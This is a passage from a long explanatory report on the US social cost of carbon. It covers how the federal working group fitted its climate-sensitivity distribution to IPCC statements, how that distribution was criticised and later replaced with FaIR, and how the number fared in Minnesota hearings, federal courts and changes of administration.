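There are good replies to the theorem. Nordhaus used two databases to examine how far consumption fell in past economic disasters, and concluded that the tail was not fat enough to trigger the theorem. He still thought the result a useful reminder to watch for cases where it is. Greenstone and colleagues cited three other analyses, including one by Pindyck, that found the theorem holds only under limited conditions, but they treated the matter as unsettled.

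The cutoff at 10 degrees also matters less in a model with a realistic ocean. In the 2010 workshop note, Roe explained that the climate's adjustment time grows roughly with the square of ECS, because heat has to spread into the deep ocean. If adjustment takes 50 years at an ECS of 1.5 degrees, it takes 5,000 years at 15. Much of the difference between an ECS of 10 and one of 20 would therefore appear after 2300, when the group's calculation stops. This applies less to PAGE, which the group ran with the same lag for every ECS, a simplification Roe warned the EPA against.

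Even if the theorem fails, a weaker form of Weitzman's point about cutoffs holds. Choosing where to cut off the distribution means deciding which disasters to count, and an analyst should defend the choice on those grounds. The group presented its limit as a constraint from the IPCC and published no results for any other. Its fourth value, $65, partly addresses the concern, but it comes from the same truncated distribution. Greenstone and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates omit any extra willingness to pay to avoid improbable but very large losses, and say they know of no federal rule whose analysis includes it.

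### Pindyck: the curve claims too much knowledge

Weitzman wanted economists to take the far tail more seriously, but Pindyck doubted that anyone could specify the distribution at all. Averaging the published distributions gives a 95th percentile of about 7 degrees, which "implies more knowledge than we probably have". Nobody knows the mean or standard deviation of f, or whether it is normally distributed, as Roe and Baker assumed. Pindyck thought the group had done the best it could with limited information, but had probably still understated the uncertainty.

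Pindyck preferred a simpler method. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he wrote that economists know neither the right distributions for the uncertain inputs nor the right equations to put them into. He thought it would be more honest to vary the important inputs one at a time and show what happens. For ECS, that might have meant publishing three DICE results for the IMAGE scenario at a 3 percent discount rate: about $18 a tonne if ECS is 2 degrees, $32 if it is 3 and $48 if it is 4.5. Readers could then see how much the result depends on ECS without anyone claiming to know the probability of each value.

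But an agency that adds up the benefits of a rule still has to choose among the three figures or weight them, and weights are probabilities. Pindyck's own proposal for catastrophes also needs probabilities. Economists and climate scientists would agree on a plausible set of disasters and rough odds for each, much as Cold War analysts assessed the risk of nuclear war without data or a reliable model. The advantage is that everyone can see the odds are a matter of judgement.

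Pindyck's criticism is also stronger for other parts of the calculation. Pindyck wrote that economists can at least argue about ECS from scientific results, whereas the functions that turn warming into lost income are "completely made up". A careful distribution for ECS can make a dollar figure seem more credible, even though the figure depends just as much on those functions.

Both economists thought the standard calculations understated the uncertainty, and neither concluded that the government should do nothing. Pindyck compared cutting emissions to buying insurance and mentioned the argument for using the group's $21 as a rough starting point for a carbon tax.

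### The case for using a number anyway

Greenstone and colleagues, all three of whom took part in the group's work, defend it by arguing that an agency can't properly compare the costs and benefits of a climate rule without a value for carbon dioxide emissions. Leaving the benefit of lower emissions out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which the Ninth Circuit had already rejected. Any model that estimates this value needs an assumption about ECS.

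One could object to the method itself. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* argues that pricing the damage from one more tonne makes sense for ordinary air pollutants, which disappear within hours or days once emissions stop, but not for a gas as long-lived as carbon dioxide. A government could instead set a limit on total emissions and look for the cheapest way to meet it. In 2010, however, the agencies were under an order to weigh costs and benefits rule by rule. The working group also restricted its values to rules with a small effect on world emissions.

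The argument from necessity shows that the agencies needed a number and that a contestable one was better than none. It gives no reason to choose the Roe-Baker curve over the log-normal, or a limit of 10 degrees over one of 20, since any of these choices would have produced a number.

The other defence is that the group was open about its method, and most of the objections above rely on facts it disclosed. *Estimating the social cost of carbon for regulatory impact analysis*, an article in Resources for the Future's magazine, calls the process a step forward in transparency and consistency. The group published the percentiles of all four curves, its reasons for choosing one, the effect of reading "most likely" differently, and the mismatch at 1.5 degrees. It also called its values "provisional and revisable".

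The most important omission was the dollar figures for three of the four curves. Because the group gave results for only one, readers could see that it had made a choice but not how much that choice changed the social cost of carbon.

Putting the IPCC's name on the distribution also caused problems, because publishing every step does not help much if readers remember only the name. Greenstone and colleagues repeated that the three constraints came from the IPCC's report. Even Pindyck, a critic, wrote that the group had fitted its curve to "the composite IPCC numbers", although the IPCC had declined to combine the studies into a single distribution.

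### Required, permitted and added

| Feature of the group's curve | Standing | What the IPCC had written |
|---|---|---|
| At least 66% between 2 and 4.5 degrees | Required | "Likely" |
| At least 90% above 1.5 degrees | Required | "Very likely" |
| Some probability well above 4.5 degrees | Required | Such values "cannot be excluded" |
| Two-thirds in the likely range and no more | Permitted | A minimum only |
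| Almost 99% above 1.5 degrees | Permitted | A minimum only |
| Median of 3 degrees, with a mode of 2.3 | Permitted by one wording, strained by the other | "Best estimate" in the summary, "most likely value" in the chapter |
| Nothing above 10 degrees | Added | A convention for drawing a graph |
| Normal distribution for f | Added | No shape |
| 95th percentile of 7.1 and mean of 3.5 | Added | No figure for either |

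Fitting the minimum of two-thirds and choosing the Roe-Baker curve made the tail fatter, while the median and the limit at 10 degrees made it thinner. Because the additions had opposing effects, they look like separate judgements, most of them reasonable, rather than an effort to reach a particular price.

The fitted distribution was consistent with the IPCC's statement, but so were many others. The working group arrived at this one mostly through its own choices, and those choices determined the mean and the upper tail, which affect the expected cost most. The group's first description of the distribution was the accurate one, because it presented the distribution as consistent with the IPCC's statement but as the group's own responsibility.

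## What happened when the IPCC changed its statement?

The IPCC revised its statement on climate sensitivity in 2013 and again in 2021, but until 2023 the federal government kept using the distribution that the Interagency Working Group had fitted to the 2007 statement. That distribution was compatible with the 2013 statement but not with the 2021 one.

| | AR4 (2007) | AR5 (2013) | AR6 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
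| Best estimate | About 3 degrees | None | 3 degrees |
| Likely range | 2 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| Low values | Very unlikely below 1.5 | Extremely unlikely below 1 | Virtually certain to be above 1.5 |
| High values | Well above 4.5 "cannot be excluded" | Very unlikely above 6 | Very likely range of 2 to 5, but higher values possible |
| Probability of the likely range on the 2010 curve | 67% | 78% | 41% |

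The last row uses the reconstruction of the group's curve from its published constraints.

### AR5 removes the best estimate

The fifth report, AR5, lowered the bottom of the likely range from 2 degrees to 1.5 and gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different central values. The group had constrained its curve to a median of 3 degrees, based on AR4's "most likely value", but AR5 had no equivalent figure to support that constraint.

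AR5 also called an ECS above 6 degrees very unlikely, meaning a probability of at most 10 percent. AR4 had given no such limit. The reconstructed 2010 curve meets it, with a 9 percent probability of values above 6 degrees. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) later treated 6 degrees as an upper limit on AR5's 95th percentile. The 2010 curve exceeds that limit, with a 95th percentile of 7.14 degrees, but the limit is stricter than AR5's wording.

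The group had updated its dollar values in May 2013, four months before AR5's volume on climate science came out, so it had no newer IPCC statement to use. According to the EPA, it adopted newer versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND, with their revised damage functions, but did not change the discount rates, the scenarios or the ECS distribution. It made minor technical revisions in November 2013 and July 2015 but kept the same ECS distribution, although by July 2015 it could have used the newer statement in AR5.

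Refitting the curve would have required someone to replace the missing median. The table below shows two ways to do this, both using a Roe-Baker curve with two-thirds of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees and the old limit of 10 degrees. One keeps the median at 3 degrees, while the other drops the median and puts a sixth of the probability on each side of the range. The last column shows DICE's published costs (IMAGE scenario, 3 percent discount rate) weighted by each new curve.

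| Curve | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Average cost in DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 fit | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Refit with the median kept at 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 | About 2% higher |
| Refit with equal tails | 2.4 | 3.0 | 7.1 | About 19% lower |

When the IPCC lowered the lower end of its range, the price could have risen slightly or fallen a good deal, depending on how the curve was refitted. The price rises in the first refit because the curve has to spread out to keep a third of its probability outside the wider range. With the median fixed, most of that third ends up above 4.5 degrees. AR5's statement about 6 degrees would have ruled out this refit, which gives values above 6 degrees a 14 percent chance. The second refit is consistent with all of AR5's statements, but so is the unrevised 2010 curve.

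### The case for a lower sensitivity

Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the government in public comments that its distribution was out of date. They argued that several newer studies put ECS closer to 2 degrees than to 3, with far less chance of very high values, and that the group should lower its estimates. Nicholas Lewis and the climate scientist Judith Curry had reached similar conclusions from observed warming and ocean heat uptake.

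The group published its response in July 2015. It pointed out that AR5 had already considered several of the studies the commenters cited, and it committed to getting outside advice before changing the distribution. It asked the National Academies for a review in two phases.

The National Academies pointed out that estimates based on recent observations, like Lewis and Curry's, may be too low. Feedbacks can strengthen as the pattern of warming changes, so the planet may look less sensitive while it is still warming than it really is. One study found that in 17 of 22 climate models, the sensitivity implied by the energy budget at the time carbon dioxide doubled was below the model's true ECS. No observation shows how large any underestimate is.

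Following the newest study would also have moved the government's carbon price up and down, because studies from the same years disagreed. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the report from the second phase, notes that Lewis and Curry's range for the transient climate response agreed with AR5's, although they argued for a best estimate near its lower end. Other studies supported higher values. One found a transient response below 1.3 degrees very unlikely, and another suggested raising the upper bound.

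The critics turned out to be right about the upper tail but wrong about the middle of the distribution. AR6 put the top of its very likely range at 5 degrees, well below the group's 95th percentile of 7.14. But it also restored the best estimate of 3 and raised the bottom of the likely range to 2.5. If the group had lowered its median to 2 in 2015, it would have had to raise it again.

### The advice not to refit

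In 2016 the National Academies recommended against updating the social cost of carbon just by recalibrating the ECS distribution to AR5, and against changing the form of the distribution in the near term. Their reason was that ECS is one of four measures that together describe how emissions lead to warming, along with the transient climate response and these two:

- The transient climate response to emissions is the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. AR5 put it at 0.8 to 2.5 degrees.
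- The initial pulse-adjustment time is how long the temperature takes to approach its peak after a sudden burst of emissions. In most detailed models it is less than a decade.

ECS is the least informative of the four about the first hundred years after a pulse of emissions, because land and oceans absorb carbon dioxide, which offsets the slow part of the warming. According to the National Academies, about 80 percent of an emitted tonne is still in the air after 5 years, 60 percent after 20 and 40 percent after 100.

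The National Academies concluded that AR5's revision "should have a minimal impact" on the social cost of carbon. That conclusion is about the climate, and it doesn't hold for every refit of the group's models. The equal-tails curve above would have cut DICE's average by almost a fifth, because ECS was the only random input in those runs and had to represent all the uncertainty about the climate. This strengthens the case against refitting, because the dollar figure would have changed a lot through an effect that barely exists in better models.

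Changing the ECS distribution alone carries a related risk. ECS and the transient response tend to rise and fall together, so a new distribution for ECS also implies one for the transient response. The 2017 report warns that this implied distribution may conflict with observations, which nobody will notice unless they check.

The advice also had a drawback, since the government had to keep using the old calculation until it could rebuild all of it. President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017, two months after the second report came out. The estimates that agencies used for the next four years kept the 2010 curve, as did the interim estimates that a reconvened group issued in February 2021.

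### One climate module for every model

The 2017 report recommended that the government use a single simple climate model instead of entering one number into three different ones. Officials would test it against detailed models on all four measures, as well as on past warming and on high- and low-emissions scenarios. The National Academies suggested updating the estimates about every five years.

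Their example was FaIR, the Finite Amplitude Impulse Response model, a short set of equations quick enough to run for thousands of draws. FaIR divides each addition of carbon dioxide into four portions that leave the air at different speeds. All four leave more slowly as the planet warms and as the land and oceans accumulate carbon. The carbon dioxide concentration determines the forcing, and the temperature responds to the forcing in two parts, one fast and one slow.

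In a model with two parts, ECS and the transient response can vary separately. The one-box formula for the transient response applies to each part, with its own lag. If the lags are, in round figures, 4 years for the fast part and 240 for the slow one, then by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, the fast part has reached 94 percent of its eventual warming and the slow part 13 percent. If each part eventually contributes 1.5 degrees, ECS is 3 and the transient response is 0.94 × 1.5 + 0.13 × 1.5, or about 1.6. If the slow part contributes 4.5 degrees instead, ECS doubles to 6 but the transient response rises only to about 2.0. An analyst who knows only that ECS has doubled therefore can't tell whether the coming century will be much hotter or only slightly hotter.

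The National Academies also proposed a way to keep the transient response and ECS consistent. In detailed models, the transient response is almost uncorrelated with its ratio to ECS, so an analyst can draw the transient response and the ratio independently, then divide the first by the second to get ECS. With a transient response of 1.8 degrees, a ratio of 0.6 gives an ECS of 3 degrees. The ends of the ratio's likely range, 0.45 and 0.75, give 4.0 and 2.4 degrees.

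### A second reading of "likely"

The 2017 report also addressed how to turn an IPCC range into probabilities. In 2010, the group had put two-thirds of the probability inside the likely range, but the National Academies put 90 percent there in their worked example.

They based this on how the IPCC arrives at its ranges. AR5's "likely" ranges are close to the 90 percent intervals in most of the supporting studies. The IPCC called them only "likely" because all the studies and models might share a structural error that none of them would reveal. An analyst can add a term for such an error to the calculation, or leave it out and qualify the result. The National Academies left it out, so the 90 percent range for the model's temperature output should also be described only as "likely".

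The choice of conversion has a large effect on the upper tail. If 90 percent of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees and the rest is split evenly above and below, the chance of an ECS above 4.5 is 5 percent. The group's curve put it at 21 percent. Neither conversion misreads the IPCC, but the 2010 method includes the uncertainty in the average cost, while the 2017 method mentions it only in a caveat, which an agency adding up benefits can easily drop.

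The National Academies called their reading one defensible option among several. They advised the group to state whichever reading it chose and to consult the IPCC's authors and reviewers about it. They also saw an opportunity for the group to tell the IPCC which quantities it needed assessed. They said the government should prefer a formal assessment, where one existed, to single studies.

### AR6 narrows the range

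AR6 gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. It assigned high confidence to the bottom of the very likely range and medium confidence to the top. It also said that values above 5 degrees could not yet be ruled out.

Much of the narrowing came from combining different lines of evidence, which AR4 had said there was no established way to do. A 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Its authors included James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, whose short-tailed estimate AR4 had treated with caution, and Kyle Armour, who with Gerard Roe had doubted that anyone could establish how independent the lines of evidence were.

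The 2010 curve does not fit the new statement. It puts 41 percent of its probability in the range that AR6 calls likely, a term that means at least 66 percent. It puts 72 percent in the range that AR6 calls very likely, which means at least 90 percent, and 16 percent above 5 degrees. An agency that still described the curve as consistent with the IPCC after August 2021 would have been wrong.

Some still argue for a lower figure. In 2025 a working group at the US Department of Energy cited a reanalysis by Lewis that corrected what he regarded as errors and outdated inputs in Sherwood's assessment. The blog post *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) gives Lewis's median as 2.2 degrees and his likely range as 1.8 to 2.7, compared with Sherwood's range of 2.6 to 3.9. The dispute is partly about the choice of priors, as it was in 2007.

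### FaIR in the 2023 estimates

The EPA followed the 2017 advice in its November 2023 report. It chose FaIR 1.6.2 over the newer FaIR 2.0 because nobody had yet adjusted FaIR 2.0 to match AR6. Another model, MAGICC, did match AR6, but its code was not public.

The EPA used 2,237 sets of FaIR's parameters that scientists had produced for AR6, rather than fitting a curve to the IPCC's words. To produce such sets, modellers draw many at random, run each one through the historical period, and keep those that agree with the evidence. Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure for a later version of FaIR in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*. They started with 1.5 million sets and kept 1,001. Together, these reproduce the IPCC's ranges for ECS, the transient response, past warming, ocean heat, aerosol forcing, carbon dioxide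 concentration and future warming in one scenario.

This method answers the Heritage Foundation authors' stronger objection, that a Monte Carlo run could pair an ECS with an incompatible rate of ocean heat uptake. In FaIR, a parameter set with a high ECS is kept only if something else, such as faster ocean heat uptake, keeps its past warming consistent with the record.

| | 2010 fit | FaIR 1.6.2 | AR6 statement |
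|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.72 | 2.05 | 2.0 |
| 17th percentile | 2.1 | 2.37 | 2.5 |
| Mode | 2.34 | 2.78 | – |
| Median | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.0 (best estimate) |
| Mean | 3.50 | 3.18 | – |
| 83rd percentile | 4.9 | 3.87 | 4.0 |
| 95th percentile | 7.14 | 5.03 | 5.0 |

The figures come from the EPA, except for the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the 2010 fit, which come from the reconstructed curve. The EPA lists those percentiles as 2.00 and 4.50, which are the ends of AR4's likely range, but the group's curve does not put equal probability below 2.00 and above 4.50.

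The median has hardly changed in thirteen years, but the 95th percentile has dropped by more than 2 degrees. In the toy case where damage rises with the square of ECS, average damage falls from 1.7 times the damage at 3 degrees to about 1.2 times. FaIR's fit to AR6 is close but not exact. The largest gap is in the transient response, whose 5th percentile is 1.36 degrees in FaIR and 1.2 in AR6.

Some of the old judgements remain. FaIR's parameter sets put almost exactly 90 percent of the probability in AR6's very likely range, so the minimum probability that "very likely" allows is again used as the estimate. The EPA points out that AR6, like AR4, does not define "best estimate". But this time climate scientists made most of these decisions while preparing the assessment and could check them against temperature and ocean records, whereas in 2010 economists and officials made them afterwards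 with only a few sentences to go on.

### Where the extra dollars came from

The EPA's central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $190, compared with $51 in the 2021 interim estimates (both in 2020 dollars). Most of the increase came from changes in discounting and damages. The narrower ECS distribution would have lowered the value on its own. Weighting the old DICE costs by FaIR's percentiles, again in the IMAGE scenario at a 3 percent discount rate, lowers the average by about 7 percent.

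The EPA reports that cutting the discount rate in the old models from 3 to 2 percent raises the social cost of carbon from $51 to $121. The other changes raise it from $121 to $190. They include the new climate model, the damage functions, the projections of population, income and emissions, and a discount rate that varies with growth.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, made a finer comparison using GIVE, one of the models behind the EPA's estimates. They began with a 2016 version of DICE:

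| Step | Value after the step | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | – |
| New climate model, projections and discounting method, at 3% | $59 | 11% |
| New damage functions | $80 | 15% |
| Discount rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $185 | 74% |

These shares depend on the order of the steps. The lower discount rate multiplies the value by 2.3, and it accounts for three-quarters of the rise when it is applied last, after the other changes have already raised the value. Applied first, it would raise the value from $44 to about $102, which is 41 percent of the total rise. The EPA's breakdown applies the discount rate first and attributes half of the rise to it. The discount rate was the largest single cause in all of these calculations.

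Neither breakdown isolates the effect of the climate model. In the comparison by Rennert and colleagues, the 11 percent combines that effect with those of two other changes, and the three may not all move the value in the same direction. FaIR's upper tail is lower, which reduces the value, but FaIR also projects faster warming in the years after a pulse, which raises the value because discounting shrinks early damage least. The EPA cites a study by Dietz and colleagues which found that DICE, FUND and PAGE all respond too slowly at first. The new emissions projections lie towards the low end of the five old scenarios, which should also reduce the value.

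Uncertainty about the climate still affects the social cost of carbon. Smith and colleagues ran their 1,001 parameter sets through DICE with a discount rate of about 3.1 percent and found a median cost of $26 a tonne, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $15 to $44. In scenarios with much lower discount rates, the top of the range was four or five times the bottom. In the $26 case, the cost was more closely correlated with the present cooling effect of aerosols (0.64, ignoring the sign) than with ECS (0.51). This supports the National Academies' argument that ECS is only one part of the climate's response.

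### Evidence since AR6

The most important challenge to AR6 concerns the transient response. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 1.9 to 2.6 degrees, compared with AR6's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4. The news report *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) gives the paper's best estimate as 2.25 degrees, a quarter above AR6's 1.8.

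Earlier studies had compared climate models with the warming observed since about 1981 and given less weight to models that warmed too fast. Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural variability, including a cooling of the eastern Pacific, held temperatures down over much of that period. They removed its effect statistically, then added a second test based on satellite measurements from 2001 to 2024. Models with a high transient response show a stronger rise than low-response models in both absorbed sunlight, as clouds and ice change, and the heat that escapes to space. The observed trends look more like those in the high-response models.

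The test relies on recent trends in the planet's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy it absorbs and the energy it emits. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update that follows AR6's methods, finds that this gap has more than doubled since 1976–1995. But any method that ranks models by their fit to observations fails if all the models share the same error. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the correction for natural variability but told Aris that the radiation trends were not yet a convincing standard. Sherwood called the conclusion plausible and expected the recent jump in temperatures to raise estimates under any method.

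Other work from 2026 supports AR6. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 and still estimated a transient response of about 1.8 degrees. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) estimated ECS from fluctuations in global temperature and got a central value of 3.00 degrees.

If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, the price would rise substantially. AR6's ratio of transient response to ECS is 0.6 (1.8 ÷ 3), so a transient response of 2.25 implies an ECS of about 3.75. If all warming is a quarter higher than expected, the harm from an extra tonne rises by about a quarter if damage is proportional to warming, as it is for deaths and energy use in GIVE, and by 56 percent (1.25 × 1.25) if damage rises with the square of warming.

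Under the National Academies' rule, a regulator would wait for the IPCC to weigh these studies together in its seventh report. The EPA's modular design would make the update simple, since analysts could replace the parameter sets without changing the rest of the calculation.

More observations will reduce some of the uncertainty much sooner than the rest. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated what scientists would learn from future records of temperature and ocean heat. Uncertainty about the transient response narrowed fairly quickly, whatever the true value. If ECS is low, the records could narrow its range by mid-century. If ECS is high, it would still be uncertain after another 80 years of data, and anyone pricing carbon would have to keep relying on judgement for the upper tail.

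## How did the number fare in hearings, courts and changes of government?

Between 2016 and 2026 the federal social cost of carbon fell by up to 97 percent, recovered, nearly quadrupled and then disappeared from federal policy. Only the near-quadrupling, in the EPA's 2023 estimates, involved a new distribution for climate sensitivity. Opponents attacked the old distribution directly, most thoroughly in a Minnesota utilities case, and lost. The federal officials who lowered the number kept the distribution but changed the discount rate and whose damages counted.

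### Climate sensitivity on trial in Minnesota

A 1993 Minnesota law requires the state's Public Utilities Commission to put a range of costs on the pollution from generating electricity, and requires utilities to use that range when they plan new power plants. The commission's values for carbon dioxide dated from 1997 and ran from 42 cents to $4.37 a ton, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group that opposed replacing them with the federal values.

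Environmental groups asked for that replacement in October 2013. A year later the commission referred the matter to an administrative law judge, LauraSue Schlatter, who had to decide whether the federal number was reasonable and the best available measure of the damage. Anyone who proposed a value had to support it by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it was more likely right than not.

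Peabody Energy, a coal company, wanted a value of zero, and much of its case was about ECS. Schlatter's report of April 2016, the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of the Further Investigation into Environmental and Socioeconomic Costs*, summarises the testimony. Roy Spencer called ECS the most important variable in predicting warming and said that nobody had proved a value for it. William Happer put it at 1 degree, arguing that no physical process amplifies the warming from carbon dioxide. Richard Lindzen put it between 0.85 and 1.5 degrees and said it was very likely below 2.

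Lindzen's range corresponds to a feedback factor between about −0.4 and 0.2, whereas the climate models that Roe and Baker cited average 0.6 to 0.7. A sensitivity in Lindzen's range would have sharply reduced the social cost of carbon. In DICE, with the IMAGE scenario and a 3 percent discount rate, the working group's average was $35.80 a tonne. An ECS of 1.5 degrees would give about $11 and an ECS of 1 degree about $4, if costs keep falling at the same rate below the lowest percentile that the group published.

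Peabody's witnesses argued that the planet had warmed much less than climate models predicted, and that the surface had not warmed for 15 years or more, which they said could not have happened if feedback were strongly positive. Happer added that each further tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet less than the one before, because warming follows the logarithm of the concentration. That is true, but ECS already accounts for this effect because it measures the warming from a doubling of the concentration.

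Peabody's criticism of the working group's curve was stronger. It pointed out that the curve assigned a higher probability than the IPCC did to ECS exceeding 1.5 degrees, that AR5 no longer gave a best estimate, and that at least 14 studies since 2011 had lowered the estimate. These were fair reasons to revisit the curve, but they were far from enough to establish an ECS of 1 degree.

Two Minnesota state agencies and a coalition of environmental groups defended the federal number. The agencies' witness Kevin Gurney replied that AR5's range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees combined evidence from past climates, models and instrumental records. The agencies also argued that AR5's wider range could raise the price, because people will pay more to avoid a risk that has become more uncertain. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who testified for the environmental groups, said that experts had since found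 methodological errors in the estimates based on twentieth-century warming. He expected a new IPCC assessment to raise the bottom of the range back to 2 degrees, and AR6 later raised it to 2.5.

Schlatter ruled against Peabody on ECS. She found the IPCC's ranges more accurate than Peabody's because they represented a comprehensive, peer-reviewed body of research with several lines of evidence. She also accepted the working group's decision to keep AR4's values in its May 2013 update. She wrote that the group could have adopted AR5's values instead, but this was a mistake, because the IPCC had not yet published AR5.

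Schlatter approved "the ECS range of 2.0-4.5 °C" rather than a probability distribution. Her four conclusions on ECS don't mention the Roe-Baker formula, the limit at 10 degrees, the median or the mismatch at 1.5 degrees that Peabody had raised. The working group's additions to the curve got through the hearing on the strength of the IPCC's reputation, largely because Peabody put its effort into disputing the IPCC.

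Schlatter did, however, reject the working group's fourth value, which represented the upper tail with the 95th percentile of its cost estimates. The agencies had compared using it to refusing to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Xcel Energy, a utility, objected that nobody had proposed a 5th percentile to balance it. Schlatter agreed that the federal number probably understated damage and represented the risk of a climate tipping point poorly, but she found that supporters of the 95th percentile had given no specific reason why it measured those risks.

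### What Minnesota changed

The commission accepted most of Schlatter's findings in the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Order Updating Environmental Cost Values* (2018). It described AR4 as the most credible source of peer-reviewed information on climate sensitivity at the time of the group's work, and made its changes elsewhere. These are the values for a short ton (0.907 tonnes) emitted in 2020, in 2015 dollars:

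| | Discount rate | Damages counted to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5% | 2300 | $12.30 |
| Federal | 3% | 2300 | $43.06 |
| Federal | 2.5% | 2300 | $63.56 |
| Federal, 95th percentile | 3% | 2300 | $126.10 |
| Minnesota, low | 5% | 2100 | $9.05 |
| Minnesota, high | 3% | 2300 | $42.46 |

The commissioners dropped the 2.5 percent rate because they found less support for it in the evidence. They also refused to add the 7 percent rate that Peabody, other utilities and large industrial customers wanted. The choice of final year mattered because about half of the value at 3 percent comes from damage after 2100, and the working group had extended its scenarios past that year without peer review. Schlatter had proposed stopping at 2200 as a compromise, but no party favoured that date, and using it would have meant altering and rerunning all three models. The commission therefore used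 2100 for the low value and 2300 for the high one.

Xcel had instead proposed keeping only the results between the 25th and 75th percentiles and averaging them across the discount rates. Schlatter objected that this would throw away half of the possible outcomes, including the extreme ones that cause most concern. The commission preferred to see the effect of each discount rate separately.

But it approvingly quoted Xcel's point that the number depends on public policy decisions with "no one correct answer", such as the discount rate and the final year. The commissioners made those decisions themselves and took climate sensitivity from the scientists. They also repeated the commission's 2007 statement that planning for the future is necessary even though the future is uncertain.

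### *Zero Zone* and judicial deference

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered the social cost of carbon in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016). Zero Zone, which makes commercial refrigerators, and other challengers asked the court to strike down the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for such equipment. The department had counted avoided carbon dioxide as a benefit and priced it with the working group's values, according to a summary by ELAW, an environmental law network.

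The challengers argued that the energy statute did not let the department count this benefit, and that it was unreasonable to compare climate benefits for the whole world with costs in the United States alone. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a cost-benefit analysis of an energy-saving measure must include the reduction in environmental costs, and they accepted the department's explanation that carbon dioxide from the United States does damage everywhere.

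The court asked only whether the department had abused its discretion or acted arbitrarily. The department needed legal authority, a reasoned explanation and an answer to the objections, but it did not have to prove that the number was right. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court concluded that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference".

The dispute over the number was therefore about legal authority and geography, and the ruling does not settle which ECS distribution an agency should use. After this ruling and the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision, an agency risked losing in court if it gave carbon dioxide no value, and had a good chance of winning if it used the working group's values and explained why. One of the challengers' lawyers, Jeffrey Bossert Clark, wrote the 2025 White House guidance against using any value.

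### From $50 to $7 and back

President Trump's March 2017 order disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. It directed agencies to follow Circular A-4, the White House's general 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, when they priced greenhouse gases. The table shows how this and later changes affected the inputs to the federal number.

| Estimates of | ECS distribution | Damages counted | Discount rates | Value for a tonne emitted in 2020 |
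|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2010 fit | Worldwide | 2.5, 3 and 5% | $50 at 3% |
| 2017 | 2010 fit | United States | 3 and 7% | $7 at 3%, $1 at 7% |
| 2021 | 2010 fit | Worldwide | 2.5, 3 and 5% | $51 at 3% |
| 2023 (EPA) | FaIR, matched to AR6 | Worldwide | 1.5, 2 and 2.5% | $190 at 2% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | No federal value |

When the EPA (2017) analyzed its proposal to repeal the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on carbon dioxide from power stations, it stated explicitly that its calculations used the Roe-Baker ECS distribution calibrated to AR4. It listed the same constraints on the distribution as in 2010 and kept the working group's three models, five scenarios and equal weights.

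FUND and PAGE calculate American damages separately, but DICE does not, so the EPA took 10 percent of DICE's worldwide figure. GAO audited the estimates in 2020 and found that counting only domestic damages reduced the value to about a seventh at the same 3 percent discount rate. This implies an American share of about 14 percent, within the working group's range of 7 to 23 percent.

The higher discount rate reduced the value by almost as large a factor again. The EPA estimated that the country would give up climate benefits in 2030 of $2.74 billion at 3 percent and $0.48 billion at 7 percent, for 415 million short tons of carbon dioxide. This equals $7.28 and $1.27 per metric ton, a ratio of nearly six. At the old worldwide value, the same emissions would have cost about $20 billion. Mooney (2017) reported in the *Washington Post* that Resources for the Future put the total fall in the 2020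 value at 87 to 97 percent.

The EPA justified its values by citing Circular A-4, which says that an analysis should focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and that agencies should use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects how society discounts future consumption, and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private capital. The EPA called its values interim, to be replaced once it could take account of the National Academies' advice. It also published worldwide values in an appendix, and a domestic value of $9 to $10 at a 2.5 percent rate.

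Critics at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, replied that the two changes hid about 98 percent of the expected damage. They argued that a domestic figure leaves out the American economy's close ties to the rest of the world, and that a 7 percent discount rate gives almost no weight to the interests of future generations. The EPA itself quoted the National Academies' warning that the models omit harm that reaches the United States through migration and through economic and political instability abroad.

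Circular A-4 allowed the EPA's approach but did not require it. White House staff told GAO that agencies had broad latitude to present worldwide effects alongside domestic ones, and could use other discount rates if they explained why. The circular also suggests an extra calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

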